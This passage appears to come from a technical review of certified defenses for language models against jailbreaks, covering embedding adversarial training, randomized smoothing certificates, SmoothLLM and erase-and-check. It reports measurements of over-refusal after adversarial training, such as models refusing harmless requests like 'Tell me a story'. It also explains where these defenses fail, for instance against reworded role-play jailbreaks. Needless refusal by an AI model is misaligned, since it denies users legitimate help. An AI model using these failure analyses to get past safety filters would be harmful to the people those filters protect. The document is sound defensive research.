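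ER-CAT did better than CAT in 18 cases, worse in 13 and equally well in 5. Its best result was on Llama-2, where all six attacks had lower success rates and utility was almost the same. GCG's success rate, for example, fell from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6% with ER-CAT. On Vicuna, ER-CAT was worse against every attack, and PAIR's success rate doubled, but the model kept far more of its utility. The clearest case against ER-CAT is Llama-3.1, where BEAST's success rate rose from 4.4% to 9.0% and utility fell from 45.71 to 29.74.

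Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and utility than CAT. That seems right for Vicuna and Llama-2, but the singular-value penalty may not be the reason. They also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and a lower weight could preserve utility on its own. They tested penalty strengths from 0.2 to 1.0 but not zero, so their results don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the lower weight.

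The averages also don't show the effect of repeated attempts. GCG succeeded in 12.6% of attempts against the CAT-trained Vicuna, but 31% of the prompts worked at least once in five tries.

### What the theorem proves

Fu and Wang derived their penalty from a theorem about a much simpler model, an embedding matrix followed by a single layer of attention without the softmax. Each prompt is a small regression problem. It contains N points with answers that follow a hidden linear rule, and one more point whose answer the model must predict.

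In training, the attacker shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead shifts the last M example points themselves by up to ρ, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. Let R be half the worst squared error that the attacker can cause, averaged over random regression problems. The theorem states that

R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, σ_min is the smallest of them, and O(·) hides constant factors. For a given matrix, a larger ε makes the fraction smaller. Training against larger embedding shifts therefore lowers a bound on the damage from changes to the input itself. The fraction also grows if some singular values are very large or the smallest is very small, which is why ER-CAT pulls them together.

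The theorem explains why embedding attacks might help against text attacks, but it is not a certificate. A certificate applies to one prompt and one actual model, while R is an average. If the worst error is 1 on one problem in a hundred and 0 on the rest, R is only 0.005, but the model still fails on that problem. Because the theorem's constants are hidden, it gives no number for Mistral or Llama. It also assumes that training exactly minimizes an upper bound on the true adversarial loss, while CAT runs ten steps of PGD.

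The bound is weak even for the simplified model. In the proof, the O(1) term is the average squared size of the correct answers, so the bound never drops below the error of a model that always predicts zero. The formula for the trained model also implies that, for a fixed embedding matrix, its predictions shrink toward zero as ε grows. Some of the robustness in the theorem may therefore come from the model making less use of its examples.

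### How much usefulness training costs

Multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage from adversarial training. Dékány and colleagues report that MixAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 60.8% to 59.1%. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal, the share the model answered fell from 98% to 40%. CAT did only slightly better, at 48.4%.

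One reason is that researchers usually run multiple-choice tests without the chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, the CAT-trained version refused 217, and the R2D2 model refused 308.

Models can also learn to refuse requests based on their wording instead of their purpose. Most harmful training prompts are commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused the command "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb when asked politely.

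A more robust model isn't always less useful. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT was much more robust than CAT and also answered more of the XSTest requests, 74% compared with about 50%. But three MixAT training runs that differed only in their random choices scored between 62.8% and 88.4%, so the score from a single run can be misleading.

Fu and Wang increased the radius in steps from 0 to 0.1 and found that the utility of CAT-trained Vicuna models dropped quickly.

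### Embedding balls and real tokens

CAT's training radius falls far short of the distance to another token. The radius is 5% of the average length of a token embedding, so a shift of that size can turn an embedding of average length by at most 2.9 degrees. We might expect the embeddings of two unrelated words to be at a right angle to each other. If both have average length, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length, or 28 times the radius.

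| Radius, as a share of average length | Largest possible turn | Distance to a token at a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 28 radii |
| 0.075 | 4.3° | 19 radii |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 14 radii |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 4.7 radii |

Related words are usually closer together than this. But even at an angle of 60 degrees, two tokens of average length are one average length apart, which is 20 times a radius of 0.05 of that length. Another token would need an almost identical vector to fall inside the ball. Fu and Wang's radius of 0.05 is an absolute distance, so its size relative to the token vectors depends on the model.

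Suppose someone used a perfect verifier to prove that no shift within the radius could make a model give a certain harmful reply to a certain prompt. The proof would cover the prompt exactly as written and small numerical errors in its embeddings, such as those from storing them with less precision. It would also cover an attacker who feeds vectors directly into the model but keeps the shifts small, though an attacker with that much access has no reason to do so.

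The proof would usually not cover even one typo or synonym substitution, because the new token would lie outside the ball. It would not cover an added suffix either, because every point in the perturbation set has the same number of tokens as the original prompt. Most paraphrases are outside the perturbation set for both reasons.

Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem. To reach a token whose embedding is at a right angle to the original, the radius would have to be 1.41 times the average embedding length, and the ball would then contain every token of average length within 90 degrees of the original. Around a harmful prompt, such a set would almost certainly include harmless prompts with the same number of tokens, and the model would have to refuse those too.

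CAT's success against suffixes and rewritten prompts is therefore due to generalization. Training on points very close to a prompt changes the model's behavior on text far outside the ball, and nobody has proved how far this effect reaches. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. A certificate for prompts that people can type has to define the allowed changes in terms of tokens, either alone or, as in some smoothing methods, together with distances between embeddings.

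## How randomized smoothing certifies text predictions

Randomized smoothing uses only the base model's answers to randomly altered copies of an input, so it avoids the loose layer-by-layer bounds that make deep transformers hard to verify. It calculates a certified radius from the share of those answers in the majority, in the same way for a network of any size or design.

The proof is easiest to follow for images with Gaussian noise. The versions for text change the noise but keep the argument.

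### The Gaussian certificate

The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). For a classifier with two labels, A and B, the smoothed model returns the label that the base model outputs most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the input x. Suppose the base model outputs A under this noise with probability p, where p is above one half. The certificate depends on a bound on how far this probability can fall when an attacker shifts x by a distance d.

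All we know about the base model is p, so the proof assumes the worst model that fits. The noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of the shifted input form two overlapping clouds of points. The worst model must answer A on a share p of the first cloud, but those points can lie anywhere in it. A gets the fewest votes after the attack if those points are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. Chen and colleagues describe this as a knapsack problem, in which we fill a fixed weight (p) with the items that add the least value (votes for A after the attack).

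With Gaussian noise, the points to choose are those farthest back from the direction of the shift. The worst base model therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, answering A behind it and B in front. The radius follows in three steps:

1. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share p of a bell curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.
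2. A shift of length d moves the center of the cloud d closer to the boundary, so the probability of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%.
3. A keeps its majority until the center reaches the boundary. The certified radius is therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(p), or 0.64 in the example.

Any other base model with the same p has a robust radius at least as large as the flat-boundary model's. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat-boundary model's smoothed prediction can change just beyond this one. With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two labels.

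More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With four times as much noise, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

### Estimating the vote from samples

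Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base model on a few noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and note the most common label.
2. Draw a new and larger set of copies (100,000) and count how often that label comes up.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence limit on p.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it in place of p in the formula for the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

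The second set has to be new. A label that won the first count partly by luck would otherwise look stronger than it is.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If p were below 0.933, 100 copies would all agree less than 0.1% of the time, since 0.933^100 is about 0.001. So when 100 copies all agree, we can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.933. For n copies, this lower bound is 0.001^(1/n).

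| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many copies makes the largest radius only about two and a half times as large. Sampling also reduces the radius when the vote is split. If 900 of 1,000 copies give the label A, the lower limit on p is about 0.87, and the radius is about 0.56 instead of the 0.64 it would be if p were known to be 0.9.

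The resulting proof can be wrong, but at 99.9% confidence, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius for a given input. The text-classifier experiments described below use 95% confidence, which allows a false certificate for up to one text in twenty.

The certificate describes the ideal smoothed model, but people use a system that approximates it by taking a vote over fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues let that system abstain when the vote is too close. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still bring the vote close to even and make the system abstain far more often.

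### Masking tokens

Text smoothing usually alters the tokens themselves. The simplest smoothing kernel replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability β, independently of the others. Suppose the base model answers A on a share p of the masked copies, and an attacker replaces d tokens. We can compare the original and altered texts under the same pattern of masks:

- With probability β^d, the masks hide all d attacked positions. The two masked copies are then identical, so the base model gives the same answer to both.
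- With probability 1 − β^d, at least one attacked position is visible. In the worst case, the base model answers A on every such copy of the original and never on the altered one.

A can therefore lose at most 1 − β^d of the vote, and its share after the attack is at least

p − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.9 and p = 0.95, five replacements leave A with at least 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54, which is still a majority. With six, the lower bound falls to 0.48, which is below a majority, so the certified radius is 5 tokens.

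| Masking probability β | Radius if p = 0.95 | Radius if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 13 |

A useful radius requires heavy masking. At β = 0.9, the base model receives about 4 words of a 40-word text, so developers usually fine-tune it on masked text first.

The bound holds no matter which tokens the attacker changes or what replaces them, including synonyms, misspellings and nonsense. Jia and colleagues' certificates cover only swaps from a list of allowed words, but they still hold if every word changes at once, so neither kind of certificate covers all the attacks the other does.

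### Replacing tokens at random

The noise can also replace a token with a random one from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each particular replacement has probability α = β/(V − 1). For one attacked position and ordinary values of p, the lower bound becomes

p − (1 − β) + α.

The extra α comes from the chance that the noise turns the attacker's token back into the original one. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and β = 0.9, α is about 0.00002, which makes no practical difference. If the noise instead replaces characters from an alphabet of 100, α is about 0.009.

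Chen and colleagues, who use both kernels for safety detectors, prove that random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking for the same p and β, as long as β is at most 1 − 1/V. They also prove that the difference disappears as the vocabulary grows. But p may differ between the kernels, because a random word can cause errors in the base model that a mask symbol does not. A lower p can easily shrink the radius by more than α increases it.

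The two kernels give different radii if p is exactly 1. Random replacement can turn any text into any other text of the same length, so a base model that always answers A under this noise must answer A on every text of that length, and the radius is unlimited. With masking at β = 0.9, the radius is still 6. Random replacement's advantage can't be used in practice, because no finite number of samples can prove that p is exactly 1.

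### RanMASK and its estimated factor

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the masking method RanMASK and applied it to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. An earlier smoothing method, SAFER, replaced words with random synonyms and could certify only swaps from a synonym list known in advance.

RanMASK keeps a fixed number k of the text's h words visible. If an attacker replaces d words, the chance that at least one of them is visible is

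Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. For 40 words, 4 of them visible and 5 attacked, Δ is 0.43, close to the 0.41 for independent masking.

The table shows the published results for AG News (news topics) and SST2 (sentences from film reviews). The median radius is the largest number of replacements certified for at least half of the texts, with misclassified texts counted as failures.

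| Share of words masked | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, median radius | SST2, clean accuracy | SST2, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | | |

Film reviews tolerate less masking than news texts because a review's sentiment often depends on one or two words, while a news text contains many clues to its topic.

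The radii are probably too large, for two reasons. One is a factor in the bound. Instead of requiring p − Δ > 0.5, Zeng and colleagues require

p − bΔ > 0.5,

where b (β in their notation) is the share of correct answers among those masked copies of the original that show at least one attacked word. The reasoning is that A cannot lose votes it never had. If the base model is right on only 80% of those copies, the attack can cost A at most 80% of Δ.

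The proof of this is valid, but b depends on which words the attacker chooses. The certification algorithm sets b to the share of correct answers over all masked copies of the clean text, which is roughly p, rather than looking for the worst choice of words.

This can produce a false certificate. For example, a ten-word text with three words visible at a time has 120 possible masked copies, and each word appears in 36 of them. Suppose the attacker can replace one word. Before the attack, the base model is right on all 36 copies that show that word and on 55 of the other 84, so p = 91/120 = 0.758. With b = 0.758 and Δ = 0.3, the rule gives 0.758 − 0.227 = 0.531 and certifies the text. But the true b for this word is 1. If the replacement misleads the base model in all 36 copies, A keeps only 55 of 120 votes, or 46%, and loses its majority.

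This happens when a model relies heavily on one word, such as "love" in a short review. Zeng and colleagues support their shortcut with an experiment in which b, averaged over random choices of attacked words, was almost equal to p. That average is the wrong measure because an attacker would choose the most important words.

For independent masking at 90%, the shortcut usually adds one word to the radius:

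| Vote share p | Radius with the proven bound (b = 1) | Radius with b set to p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The other reason seems to be a counting error. The algorithm printed in the paper raises d until the test fails, then returns the value that failed, which is one more than the last value that passed. With 40% masking, an attacked word stays visible in about 60% of the copies. Even with b set to p, the bound for one replacement is 0.4p, which can never exceed 0.5, yet the published median radius is 1. A later group that ran RanMASK on AG News got median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at 80%, 90% and 95% masking, each one less than the original figure.

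Setting b to 1 makes the certificate valid. A less conservative fix would bound b separately for each set of words the attacker might replace. A 43-word text has 43 such sets if the attacker replaces one word, but 962,598 if the attacker replaces five.

Attack tests are a poor substitute for a sound bound. With only 5% of words masked, even the shortcut cannot certify a single replacement. Zeng and colleagues still measured 68.6% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for similar ones, when the smoothed model took a majority vote, but only 13.2% when it averaged the base model's scores. TextFooler uses small changes in the output to guide its search, and a nearly unanimous vote produces almost none.

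### Deleting words to certify insertions and deletions

Masking cannot certify against an attacker who adds or removes words, because the original and altered texts then no longer line up word for word. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) solve this with noise that deletes each word with probability q and closes the gaps. They had earlier used the same noise in malware detection.

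Suppose the base model answers A on a share p of the noisy copies of the original text:

- **The attacker replaces k words.** With probability q^k, the noise deletes all k positions from both texts, and what remains is the same. The bound is p − (1 − q^k), as for masking.
- **The attacker inserts k words.** With probability q^k, the noise deletes all of them. What remains then has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original, so A gets at least q^k · p.
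- **The attacker deletes k words.** The noise deletes those same words from a share q^k of the original's copies. At most 1 − q^k of A's votes came from the other copies, so A gets at least (p − (1 − q^k)) / q^k of the vote on the altered text.

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, these bounds certify 5 replacements, 6 insertions or 21 deletions. Deletions do the least harm because the base model already handles texts with most of their words missing. Replacements are the worst case, so the certified radius for any mixture of edits is also 5. The certificate therefore covers insertions and deletions too, and its radius is no smaller than masking would give for replacements at the same p and noise rate.

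The proof contains no estimated factor. It holds for every altered text within the radius, apart from the chance of error in the sampling.

Text-CRS, an earlier method from 2024, was meant to cover insertions and deletions by shuffling words and adding noise to their embeddings. Huang and colleagues argue that its certificates cover only some of the texts within a given edit distance. By their analysis, its certified edit radius is zero for any text longer than two words.

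The CERT-ED paper tests its method with RoBERTa on five datasets, counting edits in whole words. Each certificate uses 4,000 noisy copies of the input and holds with 95% confidence. The table gives clean accuracy and the median certified radius, each time for the best of three noise rates (80%, 90% and 95%). RanMASK's radius counts only replacements.

| Dataset | Average words | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
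|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 94.84% | 93.91%, radius 2 | 93.33%, radius 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.47% | 86.87%, radius 2 | 88.26%, radius 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.65%, radius 6 | 97.81%, radius 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.16% | 97.91%, radius 6 | 98.28%, radius 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.22% | 90.10%, radius 7 | 92.07%, radius 8 |

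The task affects the radius more than the length of the text does. IMDB reviews are about as long as the spam emails, but their median radius is 2, compared with 6 for the spam emails. CERT-ED's results for the spam emails and LUN use 90% deletion, which limits the radius to 6 because 0.9^7 is below one half. At least half of the texts in those two datasets therefore reached the maximum.

Masking has an advantage on short texts, probably because it preserves the text's length and the positions of the visible words. On AG News with 90% noise, RanMASK had a median radius of 4, compared with 3 for CERT-ED. On longer texts, the many mask symbols may confuse the base model. At 95% masking, RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

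Smoothing has certified much more robustness to edits than methods that bound a network's layers. On AG News, LipsLev, which bounds the layers, verified only about one text in seven against two character edits. CERT-ED, which uses smoothing, certified at least half of the texts against two word edits, each of which can change every character in a word, and its clean accuracy was more than 18 points higher. But CERT-ED needs thousands of forward passes instead of one, and its guarantee has a 5% chance of error.

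Deletion also made the model harder to attack. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 22.1% without smoothing, 48.5% with RanMASK and 56.1% with CERT-ED, both at 90% noise. Some of the other attack results are weak evidence of robustness, because Huang and colleagues stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On SatNews, every run of Clare, an attack that can insert words as well as replace them, reached this limit against both smoothed models, so CERT-ED's score of 93.2% there is its clean accuracy.

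### Adapting the deletion rate to the text

A deletion rate of 90% leaves about 38 words of a 385-word article but only one word of a ten-word sentence. A single rate is therefore too high for short texts or too low for long ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the rate with the length of the text.

Letting the deletion rate depend on the text's length makes the proof harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate. Suppose the rate is 80% for 40 words and 81% for 41. If the attacker inserts one word into a 40-word text and the noise deletes it, the noise still deletes each original word at a rate of 81% instead of 80%, so the noisy copies of the two texts no longer have the same distribution.

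Huang and colleagues handle the mismatch by again looking for the worst base model that fits p. They group the noisy copies by how many words remain, because the attack changes the probability of every copy in a group by the same factor. The worst model gives its correct answers in the groups that become rarest after the attack. If the rate depends only on length, the bound depends on the numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements but not on the particular words, so the method can check every combination of these numbers up to the radius. As in CERT-ED, the bound holds for every altered text and contains no factor estimated from the clean one.

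A second version, AdaptDel+, also sorts texts into groups by length and tunes the rate for each group. Across four language tasks, the two methods increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

In the CERT-ED experiments, each additional edit in the radius multiplied the number of covered texts by about a million to ten million. If AdaptDel's counts grow at a similar rate, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only four or five more edits, though that would still be a large gain over median radii of 2 to 8.

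### CluCERT and the limits of semantic filtering

Masking and deletion produce texts that no person would write. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to get a stronger majority from more natural copies:

1. A language model picks out the most important words of the input, and the method discards the rest.
2. The method hides some of the remaining words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms.
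3. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The base model classifies the texts in that group, and their vote determines the radius.

The table shows the average radius reported for ChatGPT-3.5. GSM8K is a set of math word problems, and SelfDenoise asks a language model to fill in the masked words. All methods were run on the shortened inputs.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
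|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The clean accuracies in the paper, 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News, are for a different model, Vicuna.

CluCERT's bound limits the change in the vote to γΔ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Appendix A defines γ as the largest probability that an alteration changes the base model's answer, taken over all texts, alterations and masks that leave an attacked word visible. The proof also assumes that the mask fully determines the filled-in text, so the probability for each combination of text, alteration and mask is either 0 or 1. γ therefore equals 1 if the answer changes for even one combination.

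Wang and colleagues then replace γ with the vote share on the clean input, assuming that the visibility of an attacked word is approximately independent of whether the base model answers correctly. RanMASK uses the same approximation, which fails in both methods when the attacker chooses a word that the model relies on.

Setting γ to 1 would not be enough to make CluCERT's certificates sound, because other steps of the method also break the proof:

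- **Synonyms reveal the hidden word.** The proof requires the filled-in copies of the original and altered texts to be identical whenever all the attacked words are hidden. But CluCERT seems to choose synonyms of the hidden word itself. If an attacker replaces "good" with "awful", the gap will contain a synonym of "awful".
- **Grouping changes the vote.** The bound applies to the vote over all random copies, while CluCERT counts only the largest group. An altered text may produce different groups, and the paper does not bound how much this can change the vote.
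- **The radius applies to the shortened text.** One changed word in the full input may lead the language model to keep different words, so the shortened text could change by more than one word.

CluCERT reports results on mathematical problems, and its stated guarantee covers replacing any word, including a number. If a radius of 1 were a true certificate for a problem about 3 apples, the smoothed model would have to give the same answer even after the 3 was changed to 5. The reported radii are not certificates, but they may still be useful as estimates of how stable the model is under synonym swaps.

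## Smoothing certificates for prompts and jailbreaks

A smoothed classifier's certificate proves that one label keeps its majority. A chatbot's reply has no label, so the certificate can instead cover one of three yes-or-no questions from Chen and colleagues: whether a safety detector flags the prompt, whether the reply avoids opening with "sure", or whether a judge finds the reply safe. It proves that, for every prompt within the radius, at least a fraction τ of the noisy copies give the desired answer.

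Which of the three is practical depends largely on τ. If the noise masks each token with probability β and an attacker replaces d tokens, the masking bound guarantees at most β^d. With β = 0.25, that limit is 25% after a single replacement.

This rules out a useful certificate for "sure". The most likely first token must have a probability of at least 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so "sure" cannot be that token if its probability is lower. Chen and colleagues therefore set τ to 1 − 1/V, or about 0.99998 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To certify even one replaced token, the noise would have to mask more than 99.99% of the prompt. A judge's verdict has a similar problem, since a certificate with τ = 0.25 would guarantee only one safe reply in four.

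A detector's operator can set a much lower threshold and reject a prompt even if only a tiny share of its noisy copies look harmful.

### SmoothLLM's vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, proposed a smoothing defense that works with any chatbot and needs no retraining:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Get the chatbot's reply to every copy.
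3. Have a judge decide which replies are jailbreaks.
4. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the other replies.

The defense exploits how fragile GCG's suffixes are. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate below 1%.

To calculate how often the vote succeeds, they assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", which means that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the noise changes M characters. The probability that one noisy copy defeats the attack is then

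α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k upward,

if we ignore the small chance that a random replacement leaves a character unchanged. (The formula in the SmoothLLM paper has M instead of m_S in the first term, which seems to be a misprint.) The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies defeat the attack, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 upward.

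For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changed characters and k = 6, α is 0.978.

The calculation is sound, but it doesn't certify robustness, because a certificate has to cover every suffix an attacker could write and the assumption excludes any suffixes that still work after random changes. Chen and colleagues similarly note that SmoothLLM offers no certificate for individual inputs.

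### Allowing some suffixes to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two chatbots with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It fell roughly exponentially and then leveled off. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, the fitted curve was

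success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker assumption. A suffix is "(k, ε)-unstable" if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. This multiplies the earlier value of α by 1 − ε.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization wants the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6, which gives α of at least 0.929 for the 240-character prompt. They suggest ten copies. By their formula, the defense would already succeed 98.6% of the time with three copies, and 99.998% with ten.

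The last figure is probably far too optimistic, because the 5% is an average over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of the suffixes work despite any amount of noise and the others always fail after six changes. The measured success rate would still be 5%, but the vote could never stop those 5% of suffixes, however many copies it used. The formula applies only if every suffix meets the 5% limit.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the defense. Their result is best understood as an estimate for attacks similar to the ones they measured.

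### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a method that makes no assumption about how suffixes respond to noise. It uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each removal. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

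The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags the original request, the method therefore rejects the attacked prompt too, whatever the added tokens are.

The certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which anyone can measure without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method certifiably detects 92% of 520 requests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. DistilBERT, a small classifier they fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. Without the erasing step, a 20-token attack made the same classifier miss every harmful request.

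Erase-and-check is deterministic in that it checks every shortened version of the prompt instead of a random sample. But Llama 2's outputs vary from run to run, so the 92% is an average detection rate.

Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes than a majority vote over the same shortened versions could. With d = 20, a vote could certify suffixes of at most 10 tokens, because part of any longer suffix would remain in more than half of the versions. Erase-and-check flags the prompt if even one version is flagged. This one-sided rule makes sense for safety, since attackers have little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

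The disadvantage is that any of the 21 checks can falsely flag a harmless prompt. If each check had an independent 1% error rate, the method would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The actual rate was about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. But the harmless prompts tested were simple requests written by ChatGPT, on topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie, so false alarms are probably more common on sensitive topics.

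Some false alarms follow directly from the guarantee. If someone writes a harmful request and then adds "explain why this is dangerous", the method has to reject the prompt, because it must reject any request that the filter flags, whatever short text is added.

Kumar and colleagues also extend the method to tokens inserted in the middle of a prompt. If the tokens form one continuous block, the number of versions to check grows with the prompt's length times d. With DistilBERT, this took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the tokens can be scattered anywhere, the number grows roughly as the prompt's length to the power d, and six tokens took 28 seconds. None of these guarantees applies when an attacker replaces words in the request itself.

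### Attacks that reword the request

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both target attacks that add unusual text to an otherwise plain request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested both defenses on 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language, collected from more than 40 public sources. In many of these prompts, the harmful request is part of a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, so there is no suffix to damage or remove.

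The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded against six models with downloadable weights. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of characters changed.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 (30B) | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 0% | 0% | 1% |
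| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% |

Neither defense made much difference on average. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this for SmoothLLM, since a story with some typos still means the same thing. The choice of model mattered far more, as four of the six models refused every prompt even with no defense.

The increase for Phi-4 suggests that noise can weaken a model's refusals more than it weakens the attack. This is weak evidence on its own, because the difference (p-value of about 0.03) is one of 30 comparisons across models and defenses, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for that. Chen and colleagues saw a larger effect when they tested Vicuna against ICA, an attack that uses long, natural-looking prompts. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defense, 30% when random tokens were masked and 16% when random tokens were replaced. In both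 defenses, another model tried to repair the text before Vicuna responded.

The erase-and-check rate was 13.16% whether the method could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. This fits the prediction that cutting off the end of a role-play doesn't expose a plainer harmful request. But parts of the test are hard to reconcile with the original method. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with the filter, which should not happen because a filter in front of a chatbot can only block replies. The audit also counts 91 successful jailbreaks as misses even though every erased version was unsafe. Kumar and colleagues' method rejects a prompt if the filter flags any version.

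The audit is consistent with the erase-and-check theorem, which covers only tokens added to a request that the filter already recognizes. A reworded request counts as a new request, so detecting it depends entirely on the filter.

### Certifying a detector against replaced tokens

Chen and colleagues certify a detector against an attacker who may replace any tokens in the prompt. They smooth the detector as follows:

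1. Mask each token, or replace it with a random one, with probability β = 0.1.
2. Use a diffusion language model, which is trained to restore corrupted text, to repair the result.
3. Ask a chatbot, with instructions to act as a safety detector, whether the repaired prompt is safe.
4. Repeat this a million times and calculate a lower limit, with 99% confidence, on the share of copies that the detector flags. Call this limit p.
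5. Find the largest number of replaced tokens for which the bound on the flagged share is still at least τ = 0.000046.

They did this for 50 AdvBench prompts. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 processors. The table shows the average certified radius for each detector. The last row uses SmoothLLM's noise and counts characters instead of tokens.

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
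|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (tokens) | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Random replacement (tokens) | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
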